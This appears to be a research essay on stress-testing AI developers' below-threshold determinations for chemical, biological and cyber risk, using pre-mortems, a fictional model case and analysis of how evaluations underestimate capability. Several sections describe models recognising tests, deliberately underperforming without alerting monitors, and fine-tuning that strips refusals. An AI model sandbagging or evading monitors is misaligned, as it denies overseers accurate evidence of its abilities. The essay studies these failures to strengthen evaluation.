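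A recent workshop suggests what an organiser gains by leaving details open. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) asked teams of experts to play a well-resourced group deciding whether a hypothetical AI tool would help it cause harm with a biological agent. The tool was meant to monitor samples for any disease-causing organism. The teams concluded that it would be little use for designing an agent and would make their plans slower and more complicated. They thought it more realistic to attack the monitoring system itself, by corrupting its data or undermining confidence in it. If the organisers had specified that someone used the tool to design a pathogen, the teams would have had no reason to consider such an attack. Leaving details open also slowed the exercise, because teams sometimes argued over what to focus on, but the organisers thought the most valuable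 ideas came from those discussions. This was one pilot, and its organisers were judging their own workshop.

A sensible middle course is to specify the kind of harm, its scale and that the model made a difference, but leave the attacker and the route open. This also keeps operational detail out of a document that many people will read.

The date chosen for the imagined harm also affects which causes challengers suggest. If the harm happened a month after release, they will look for things that were already true when the testers did their work. If it happened two years later, they will think of better tools, further training and new kinds of user. A determination may cover only a limited period, such as the one-year margin in Buhl and colleagues' safety case. Stories about harm well after that period don't count against the determination, although they may show when it should expire. With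 enough challengers, an organiser can give half an early date and half a late one.

The hardest choice is whether to assume that the determination was wrong or only that harm occurred. Heuer and Pherson treat these as separate methods. In their pre-mortem, analysts imagine learning that "our analysis was wrong". In their "What If?" analysis, analysts suppose that an unexpected event has occurred and work out how it could have happened, without being told that anyone made a mistake. Heuer and Pherson recommend "What If?" analysis where people have a fixed belief that something will not happen, as is the case with some determinations.

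| Stipulation | Stories that challengers will probably write | Stories that they will probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The determination was wrong. | Faults in the tests or in the reasoning from them | Harms that the threshold never covered |
| A mass-casualty attack took place. | Anything, including other companies' models and broken safeguards | None in principle, but many stories will have no bearing on the determination |
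| Attackers caused mass deaths and would have failed without this model. No safeguard broke. The determination had given no warning. | Faults in the tests, and harms that the threshold missed | Broken safeguards and other companies' models |

The third wording fits best because it allows for a determination that was true but too narrow. The entries in the table are reasoned guesses, since the experiments on prospective hindsight did not compare wordings like these. A developer could compare them with little effort by giving different wordings to different challengers.

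### Finding what the stories left out

Challengers write about what occurs to them, so several may pick the same weak point while nobody looks at the others. Intelligence analysts can address this with a "structured self-critique", which Heuer and Pherson suggest as the next step when a pre-mortem leaves questions unresolved. The whole team switches from defending its analysis to criticising it and works through a fixed list of topics. These include which one or two assumptions would overturn the judgement if they were false, whether evidence that ought to exist if the judgement is right is missing, and whether someone could be deceiving the team. The possible deceiver in intelligence work is a foreign government, but for an evaluator it might be the model, if it underperforms in tests on purpose.

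Barrett and colleagues borrow a similar check from engineering. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, engineers go through a design piece by piece and apply a set of guidewords, such as "more", "less" or "late", to each piece. Barrett and colleagues propose applying the guidewords to every claim, assumption and item of evidence in a safety argument. For example, applying "more" to a test's time limit means asking what the model would do with ten times as long.

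A guideword sweep covers every premise on the list but no others, whereas a failure story can reveal a premise that nobody wrote down. It makes sense to collect the stories first, so that the list doesn't narrow what people imagine, and then sweep the list.

Barrett and colleagues also propose tests for the person who makes the final decision. In one, the decision-maker predicts how the argument would change if a piece of evidence turned out to be weaker or if people used the system differently. An executive who cannot say what would follow from a faulty novice trial doesn't understand the determination well enough to sign it. In another test, the decision-maker raises plausible objections without help. The decision-maker also keeps a list of what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item.

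There is little evidence that these methods work. Barrett and colleagues applied theirs to a fictional robotics company and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but have not yet given the tests to decision-makers. The intelligence methods are much older, yet *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that they had received little systematic evaluation.

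### A fictional case

Suppose that a developer, Larkfield, has a threshold for models that could give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a chemical or biological weapon. Larkfield determines that its new model, L4, falls short. The organiser finds four premises in the file:

1. L4 scored 58% on a benchmark of specialist questions, where human specialists average 70%, and this is about the best that L4 can do.
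2. L4 gives novices little help. In a trial with 20 novices and a harmless stand-in task, 3 of the 10 who had L4 finished, and so did 2 of the 10 who had only the internet.
3. Six specialists red-teamed L4 and found its advice no more useful than a textbook.
4. The attackers to worry about are novices working alone.

The organiser recruits eight challengers from outside the testing team and reads them this stipulation: "It is December 2027, a year after release. Attackers have killed more than a thousand people with a weapon of the kind the threshold covers. They would have failed without L4. No safeguard broke. Why did the determination give no warning?" Three of their stories follow.

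Story A: "The testers gave L4 one attempt at each question and no search tool. Within months of release, free software let anyone run L4 for hours with access to published papers and a second copy checking its work. In that setup, L4 caught the mistakes that had stopped the novices in the trial."

Story B: "L4 was already good enough on the day of the trial. Several of the ten people who had it gave up early, and Larkfield treated a lead of one person as no real difference. The attackers had no more training than the volunteers."

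Story C: "The attackers weren't novices. Two had worked for years as laboratory technicians and had the practical skills that the volunteers lacked. They needed help with planning the project and with questions outside their own jobs. L4 gave them that help, but it never gave significant help to a novice."

Larkfield can't dismiss Story B by pointing to the trial. If L4 really raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, a trial with ten people in each group would show the L4 group ahead by one person or less about 23% of the time. With 60 people in each group, the L4 group would be ahead by ten percentage points or less only about 1% of the time. A larger trial could also distinguish between the three stories if it included technicians and a group of novices with better tools. The record sheet lists what each story predicts for people with L4 compared with similar people without it.

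| Record sheet: L4, release version | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challengers who blamed this premise | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| False premise | 1 (best that L4 can do) | 2 (little help to novices) | 4 (lone novices) |
| The determination, if the story is right | False | False | True but too narrow |
| Prediction: novices with L4 as first tested | No clear gain | Clear gain | No clear gain |
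| Prediction: novices with L4, better tools and more time | Clear gain | Clear gain | No clear gain |
| Prediction: technicians with L4 as first tested | No clear gain | No firm prediction | Clear gain |
| Cheapest first check | Rerun the benchmark with tools and repeated attempts | Read the trial logs for people who gave up early | Have a few technicians try the stand-in task with L4 |

The checks in the last row would take days, while the larger trial might take months. The checks can't settle the matter, but Larkfield could use them to find out which groups the trial most needs.

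None of the eight challengers mentioned the specialists in premise 3, so the organiser goes through the premises with guidewords. The word "early" raises the question of whether the specialists tested the release version or one from before the final round of training. Nobody in the room knows, so the question goes on the sheet too.

### Ways it goes wrong

The exercise can become a ritual. Heuer and Pherson warn that "going through the motions is of limited value", and they report research showing that people assigned to play devil's advocate are much less effective than people who believe their objections. The group may even become more attached to its view, smugly believing that it has considered the alternatives. Heuer and Pherson expect pre-mortems to do better, but a developer that holds one before each release, with the launch date already public, could easily have the same problem.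 One warning sign is that the same few stories come up each time. Barrett and colleagues suggest another, which is that doubts about individual points appear in the argument but never affect its conclusion.

Senior staff can silence people without meaning to. McDermott attended a class in 2022 at which Klein showed the participants an agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke. When he asked who had privately questioned the agenda, people all over the room raised their hands. They had kept quiet even though they had nothing at stake beyond a day's training. In a company, team members often hold back even when the leader asks for honest criticism, according to an article in McKinsey Quarterly. Koller and Lovallo advise that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. At an AI developer, the same reasoning would exclude the head of the evaluation team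 and whoever is responsible for the launch. Klein has the project manager read first, which may encourage others if the manager is frank, but can also show them how much frankness is welcome. Having participants submit their stories in writing, without names, avoids the problem.

*Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) describes using the method on US defence strategies. Between 2002 and 2007, Miller led an outside red team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon. Miller and Rosenblum write that the team and the sponsors learned something new from the pre-mortem every time. Learning something new is a low bar, and this is their own account, but few people have used the method so often on judgements about adversaries. They warn that internal opponents may use the list of problems to kill a strategy, that the results may reach the press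 or Congress, and that participants may weaken the strategy in a futile attempt to remove every risk. Their answer was to hold the exercise quietly, among people who trusted one another, and to keep no written record.

An AI developer has similar reasons for secrecy, and a convincing story about how someone used a model to cause mass deaths may itself be dangerous to circulate. But without a record, nobody can later check whether the developer followed up the objections, and an outside reviewer has nothing to review. As a compromise, the developer can tightly restrict access to the full stories and share a sheet that gives only the premises and the proposed observations. Larkfield's sheet contains nothing that would help an attacker.

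Finally, some stories may be too vague to test. "The evaluations weren't rigorous enough" will be true of almost any determination, and no result could refute it. The organiser should return such a story to the challenger and ask which evaluation fell short and what a more rigorous one would have found. Sometimes the challenger can't answer but is still uneasy. Barrett and colleagues would treat that unease as a reason to search in a more directed way, and would record whether it remains afterwards.

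### Language models as challengers

Developers will be tempted to use a language model for this exercise because it can read the whole file in minutes, has no career at risk and can write a hundred failure stories overnight. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that imagining failure helps models when they can correct their own work. There is much less support for trusting a model's list of reasons why someone else's judgement is wrong.

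In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list possible harms and analyse their consequences before answering a request. Other language models scored the harmfulness of answers to a set of harmful requests about finance, law and medicine on a five-point scale. The method lowered the score of Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, from 3.12 to 2.02, while an ordinary safety instruction lowered it only to 2.39. *SIMMER* (2026) reports a similar gain in planning. Prompting GPT-5.4 to check for possible failures before writing a plan reduced failures by an average of 1.48 per plan across 100 tasks, including 0.58 latent failures.

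In both cases the model foresaw a problem and then wrote something better. A challenger can't repair a determination this way, because whether L4 can help a technician doesn't depend on how the determination is written. Forecasting is a closer comparison. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* found that a pre-mortem prompt alone did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did the combined prompt.

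The most useful evidence comes from Reber and colleagues, who found that the cruxes models named in advance were a poor guide to the real ones. For basketball games, only 13.4% of the distinct questions appeared in both sets, compared with 39.2% after a random shuffle. Reading the questions off a single finished forecast did better, at 18.8% compared with 25.1% for a shuffle. Most of the models were small, so the size of the gap may not hold for the best current systems.

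Comparing many forecasts worked much better. On average, any five of the nine forecasts for a game contained 61% of the distinct points of disagreement found in all nine, and any seven contained 83%. An organiser could copy this procedure by having the model assess the determination ten times from scratch, each time giving a probability that the determination is correct. Another model would then compare all 45 pairs of assessments and list the factual questions on which they differ. Reber and colleagues leave open whether this works for documents that don't end in a number, which is a reason to ask for the probability.

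The procedure misses any question that the model overlooks every time, which is a serious weakness here. If all ten assessments overlook the technicians, they won't disagree about them, and the question will never appear on the list. Human challengers with different backgrounds are still the best protection against that. Asking a model to challenge a finding about itself or a closely related model also creates a conflict of interest, particularly if the developer isn't sure that the model was trying during the tests.

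Models could instead help people write better stories. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a system that searches 2,034 past AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product and drafts scenarios of how similar failures might happen there. In comparisons judged mainly by a language model, its choice of incidents beat a generic alternative 86.2% of the time. Only 21 users tried it, but they considered a broader set of risks and relied more on real incidents to justify their judgements. Challengers could read such incidents before writing their stories, though these will help less with mass harm, which has few precedents.

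### What developers have published

No AI developer appears to have published a pre-mortem on a below-threshold determination as of December 2026. Some may hold them privately, as Miller and Rosenblum did.

The closest published example is a workshop run by Batalis and colleagues, who are university researchers rather than AI developers. Experts worked in groups of four or five, with fields mixed as far as possible, and spent about an hour on each of three tasks: proposing a useful AI capability, planning its misuse, and working out how to introduce it safely. They knew from the start that the third session would address the problems they raised in the second, and the organisers believe this made them more candid. The organisers also found that discussions drifted when people lacked basic knowledge of one another's fields, and they recommend more background material or an introductory session.

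The participants had no determination to challenge and no test results to question, because the tool did not exist. They also reasoned forwards from an attacker's choice, whereas challengers in a pre-mortem reason backwards from a harm. The proposal from Barrett and colleagues does examine a real safety argument, premise by premise, but nobody has to suppose that the argument failed. A developer that wanted to publish the first full example could combine the workshop's mixed groups and role-play with the premise-by-premise review from Barrett and colleagues, and tell participants to assume that the argument failed.

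## How could the tests have missed what the model can do?

In two of the three stories about Larkfield's L4, the model was above the threshold and the tests failed to show it. In Story A, the testers allowed only one attempt at each question and no search tool, and in Story B, the trial was too small to show that L4 helped. Real tests can go wrong in these ways and in several others. Researchers have measured how much some of these errors can change a score, and an organiser can use their figures to separate stories that could overturn a determination from stories that would barely change it.

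### Runs that end too early

An AI agent works through a hard task in many steps. It runs a command, reads the result, changes its approach and tries again. Testers limit each run, often by the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). If the agent reaches the limit, the testers record a failure, even if it was nearly finished.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with Irregular, a company that does similar testing, to measure how larger token budgets affect success on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens, far more than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of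 percentage points. The average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so an attacker could easily afford longer runs than many testers had tried. AISI had enough runs to show that the success rate kept rising, but too few to estimate it precisely.

AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the same gap as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A token limit affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break completely into The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.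 The end-to-end attacks in OpenAI's Critical threshold are long tasks of this kind.

The effect is much weaker in some subjects than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On five of the benchmarks, they compared the score at the largest budget evaluators typically use with the score at a larger one.

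| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
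| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks show small gains partly because evaluators already use large token budgets for them. When AISI started with a smaller budget of 1 million tokens and raised it to 10 million, performance on software tasks rose by about 25%.

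On HealthBench, by contrast, a computing budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. This makes a small budget a more plausible reason for missing a capability in cybersecurity than in written advice on laboratory work. But the explanation is incomplete, because models also improved with larger budgets on Humanity's Last Exam, which they answered without tools.

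Newer models usually made better use of large budgets than older ones did. A developer that keeps the same budget limit so that scores stay comparable may therefore underestimate each new model's capabilities by more than it underestimated the previous model's.

### Too few attempts and missing tools

Testers can also give a model too few tries. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers to the same problem, scores rose on all five benchmarks, by factors of 1.11 to 1.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points if the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points if they did not. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares one attempt with up to four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. With the extra attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7% and Astra's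 from 88.0% to 99.2%.

A model may be unable to use a larger budget without suitable tools. A long run soon exceeds the amount of text a model can consider at once, so AISI gave its models a tool that condensed earlier work. Prompts also matter, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats everything from their wording to access to outside software as part of elicitation. A challenger who blames elicitation should name the change that would have changed the result, because "better prompts" is too vague to test.

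Larger budgets bring diminishing returns. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ten leading models plateaued on long runs. Extra parallel attempts brought limited benefit because the models often could not recognise which of their answers was right. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but with shrinking gains. At the largest budgets, they improved more slowly than they would have by making independent fresh attempts. A tester with a large budget should therefore divide it between long runs and fresh attempts, since a single long run could miss an ability that several shorter ones would reveal.

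To check for a budget that is too small, testers can plot the score against the budget and see whether it is still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope there as

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2,

which gives the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. The slope is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as weak growth. By that standard, all ten models that AISI ran on its short cybersecurity challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. In such a case the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and a determination that treats it as the upper limit has a gap that a challenger can point to.

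### Refusals and further training

A safety-trained model may score badly because it refuses to answer. If testers count refusals as failures, they mistake the safeguard for a lack of ability. This matters most for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters, because anyone can download it and train the refusals away. Attackers can also train it further in a dangerous subject, and testers can't reproduce the effect of that training by prompting.

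Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

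The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, the team then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

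Retraining raised the model's score on one set of long-form questions about biological threats from zero to above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, and a reader who saw only that score would have concluded that the model knew nothing useful. The retrained model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it for that task.

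Training made little difference to performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model tested could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this mostly to general weaknesses, as the model managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused in these tests, and the browser rarely helped.

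OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either subject. Part of the evidence was a comparison with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. This reasoning depends on o3 having been rated correctly, because if o3 had really been above the threshold, a slightly weaker model might have been above it too.

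OpenAI's rating of o3 was a close call in biology. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and noted that o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in procedures, so METR thought it especially important to the rating. A challenger could build a failure story on this alone, in which the attackers turned out not to need the skill that ProtocolQA measured.

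METR's 17 recommendations included reporting how many failures were refusals and how many showed a lack of ability, and plotting scores against computing budget. OpenAI published refusal-free results and a budget plot for one evaluation. It did not publish clear criteria for a High rating, although it told METR that it had set thresholds internally in advance. Without those criteria, an outside challenger cannot tell how much better gpt-oss would have had to perform to change the determination.

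Even this "worst case" was an estimate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools and small training sets, and that their cybersecurity data had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Further training is still a good way to check a below-threshold finding for any model that attackers could obtain. For a closed model, a less demanding check is to test a copy trained not to refuse and report the refusal rate beside every score.

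### Stand-ins for the real task

Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes. Wallace and colleagues called most of the biology evaluations for gpt-oss "benign proxies", which measured how well the model handled important steps. A proxy can overstate or understate what the model can do, depending on what it leaves out.

Suppose a real project has ten steps, one of which stops almost every beginner. If the substitute task omits that step, most volunteers will finish with or without the model, and the trial will show no uplift, even though the model might give excellent help with the missing step. Omitting the hard step can also make a model tested alone look more dangerous than it is, because it may complete the easier version.

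Nobody can directly measure how far a proxy test's result is from performance on the real task without having people attempt that task, but comparing several proxies gives some idea. The retrained gpt-oss did better than experts on one biology test and worse on another, so a developer that had used only one of them could have concluded either that the model outperformed experts or that it didn't, depending on the test.

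In cybersecurity, testers can get much closer to real conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws or prepared routes. Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest group. But it scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the task is only to turn known flaws into working attacks.

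However, more realistic tests do not always produce lower scores. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a company network called Zero Energy with no intentional way in, and had the network's security design reviewed. Both Astra models broke into it. A developer therefore cannot correct for artificial tests by subtracting a fixed amount from its scores.

The organiser can check a proxy by listing the steps of the real task and asking specialists which one usually stops people. Testers then see whether the proxy includes that step and, if it doesn't, build a small test of it. OpenAI tried something similar in biology with TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote up procedures they had used in the laboratory that weren't available online, then added questions about what had gone wrong. OpenAI kept 52 procedures and compared models with 12 independent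 experts. The questions cover practical knowledge that papers often omit, but they test written answers, so they can't show whether a beginner could follow the advice at the bench.

### Benchmarks that are too easy or too familiar

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show improvement. It is contaminated when a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. Contamination raises scores, which can make a developer too cautious, but it can also hide a jump in ability. A developer may conclude that a new model is below the threshold because it scores only a little higher than the last one, which was below it. If contamination inflated the last model's score, the jump will look smaller than it was.

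When OpenAI tested Astra, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, and the company worried that some of the software flaws used in the test had appeared in the model's training data. *Path to Astra* describes a new version of the test, which OpenAI built from 20 recent high-severity flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All 20 were from June to August 2026.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | Rebuilt version |
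|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Both scores fell sharply, but Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 points to 33.5. The original benchmark had understated the difference because Astra could not score above 100%, and contamination may have raised Sol's score too. A developer that used the original benchmark as its main evidence might have described Astra as a moderate advance on a model below Critical. OpenAI had other evidence and rated Astra Critical.

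The fall in the scores does not measure contamination alone, because the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI notes that some may not permit a full attack under the test's conditions, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%. The test has only 20 flaws, so each one accounts for five percentage points.

Sol's 5.5% was also too low. The new benchmark was built to remove one error, but it introduced another by limiting each run to 300 turns. OpenAI reports that Sol, the older model, scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using that score reduces Astra's lead to 27.5 points, which is still wider than its lead on the original benchmark.

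AISI deliberately made a similar trade-off. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short cybersecurity tasks, because without the limit they solve so many that AISI can no longer calculate their time horizons. The limit lets AISI compare models, though it acknowledges that the results understate what they can do. The comparisons are useful for following a trend, but a developer should not quote the resulting horizon as the most a model can do.

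Saturation also complicates the budget check. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that extra computing has little effect if the tasks are all too easy or so hard that a model almost never solves them. Scores that stay flat as computing increases are reassuring only if the benchmark contains tasks of middling difficulty, where more computing could have made a difference.

Testers can check for contamination with tasks created after the model was trained. They should run older models on both the old and the new tasks, because a change in the gap between models may be more informative than a change in any one score. Human experts can attempt a sample of each. If they find the new tasks no harder but the model does much worse on them, contamination is the likely explanation.

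### What no successes in 20 tries can rule out

If 20 novices attempt a harmless substitute task with a model's help and none succeeds, the result still falls well short of ruling out that the model is dangerous.

Let p be the true chance that a novice with the model succeeds. The chance that one novice fails is 1 − p, and if the novices work independently, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

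(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

If the true success rate were about 14%, one in 20 trials of this size would still end without a single success. The trial therefore can't exclude that rate by the usual standard, though this doesn't mean the rate is likely. A two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, has an upper limit of 16.8%.

| Participants, none of whom succeeds | Highest compatible success rate (95%, one-sided) |
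|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Whether a 14% success rate matters depends on how many people might try. At that rate, 50 novices making one attempt each would produce about seven successes. Even if a control group also had no successes, the model might have raised the success rate from nearly zero to 14%.

The same calculation applies when a model repeats a task. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each condition. A model that fails all five could still have a success rate as high as 45%. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail five times in a row 59% of the time, yet an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

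Tests can also miss an ability because of how testers count successes. When McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models, they counted a task as within reach only if the model solved it in at least two runs, to exclude lucky successes. This makes sense for tracking progress, but a developer testing for dangerous abilities would be discarding its best evidence if it dismissed a single real success as luck.

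The table assumes that participants succeed or fail independently. If all 20 worked from the same faulty instruction sheet, their failures provide little more information than one person's. Before the trial, the developer should decide what success rate would worry it and choose the number of participants accordingly. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 people, which few developers could manage for a laboratory task. When a large trial is impractical, the developer can at least report in its determination both that no one succeeded and the highest success rate compatible with that result.

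### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. It may also sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose. A model that suspects a test will not necessarily sandbag and might even try harder, but its score is weaker evidence of what it would do for an attacker.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time in a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of samples from its own scenarios at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum.

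These tests mainly measured whether Astra would misbehave rather than whether it had a dangerous ability, so the rates may not carry over to tests used for a capability determination. The rates also count only suspicions that the model put into words. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour told it little about Astra, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days. OpenAI suggests that test-aware runs can be treated much like contaminated ones.

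OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, in tests without alerting monitors designed to detect it. The result does not show that Astra ever sandbags unprompted, but it weakens any assurance a developer might offer that its monitors would have noticed. Only nine months earlier, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had judged that models of the time were unlikely to avoid detection by basic monitoring.

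That paper also describes a way to test sandbagging detection methods. One team trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions and trained the others as decoys. A second team then tried to identify which models were sandbagging. Because the first team already knew, the exercise could show whether the second team's methods worked. A developer that relies on sandbagging detection in a determination could run the same kind of exercise on its own monitors and attach the result to the determination.

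A simpler check is to recalculate the result without the runs in which the model showed signs of awareness. OpenAI did this for its simulation. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer in the tasks where neither model showed awareness, so the comparison did not depend on the runs that showed it. The same check is worth running on a capability score, although it would miss any awareness the model didn't express.

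Further training can help expose hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to use certain abilities only when a prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the abilities without the password. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. The researchers had hidden these abilities on purpose, and a model that chose to sandbag might respond differently.

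"The model hid its ability" can explain any low score, so an organiser should accept this explanation only if it comes with a testable prediction. A challenger might predict that brief training on a few demonstrations will raise the score far more than those demonstrations could teach. If the score hardly moves, the explanation is much weaker. This test also helps distinguish a hidden ability from one the model has to learn from scratch.

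### When heavy elicitation overstates the danger

A developer can reply that testers who push a model to its limit may measure performance no attacker could achieve. Good evidence supports this in some settings. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional capture-the-flag challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer might be able to fail that many times, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

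AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms. A model whose activity is easy to detect can therefore succeed in these networks but fail against a company that monitors its own. AISI's most recent tests of the Astra models also ran with safeguards disabled, but this is not a flaw here because a determination concerns the model's ability, not its safeguards.

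McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's answers was right, which assumes that the user can tell which answer is right. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. This stricter scoring made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

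The reply is therefore more persuasive about some kinds of misuse than others. An attacker who writes an exploit can run it on a copy of the target and learn at once whether it works, so a test that allows many attempts is realistic. Someone following laboratory advice may need weeks to discover that one answer was wrong, and may never learn which one. The cost of many attempts is a weaker defence, because AISI's longest cybersecurity runs already cost less than many people spend on a weekly food shop, and token prices tend to fall after a determination is made.

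McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring at large budgets, to indicate what well-resourced attackers could do, and at small budgets, to indicate how accessible the ability is to everyone else. A developer could do the same with tools and feedback, reporting one score under the most favourable conditions it can arrange and another under the conditions it expects attackers to face. If the model crosses the threshold only under the favourable conditions, a below-threshold finding depends on attackers lacking the money, skill or feedback that the testers supplied. The developer should list that assumption among its premises so that a challenger can attack it.

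## How could the attacker, the route or the threshold have been wrong?

In Story C about Larkfield's L4, every test result could have been accurate. L4 gave novices no significant help, as the trial suggested, but the attackers were technicians. A finding can be based on accurate measurements and still consider the wrong attacker, the wrong way of using the model or the wrong level of danger. Testing with larger budgets and better prompts won't reveal such a mistake.

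### Who the attackers are

How much a model helps depends on what its user can already do. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. These invented figures show how the same model could help three kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Chance of success at each step, without the model and with it | Whole project without the model | Whole project with the model |
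|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% rises to 20% at every step | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Trained group that lacks one skill | 90% at four steps either way; 5% rises to 50% at the fifth | 3.3% | 33% |
| Expert team | 90% rises to 95% at every step | 59% | 77% |

The model multiplies the novice's chance of success by 32, but only to about one in 3,000. The trained group's chance rises tenfold, from about one in 30 to one in three, because the model removes the only serious obstacle the group still faced.

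A trial with novices would almost certainly produce no successes in either group. A trial with ten expert teams in each group would produce about six successes without the model and eight with it, a difference that could easily be luck. A developer that ran both trials would miss the attackers who gained most, though it might think it had covered everyone from beginner to expert.

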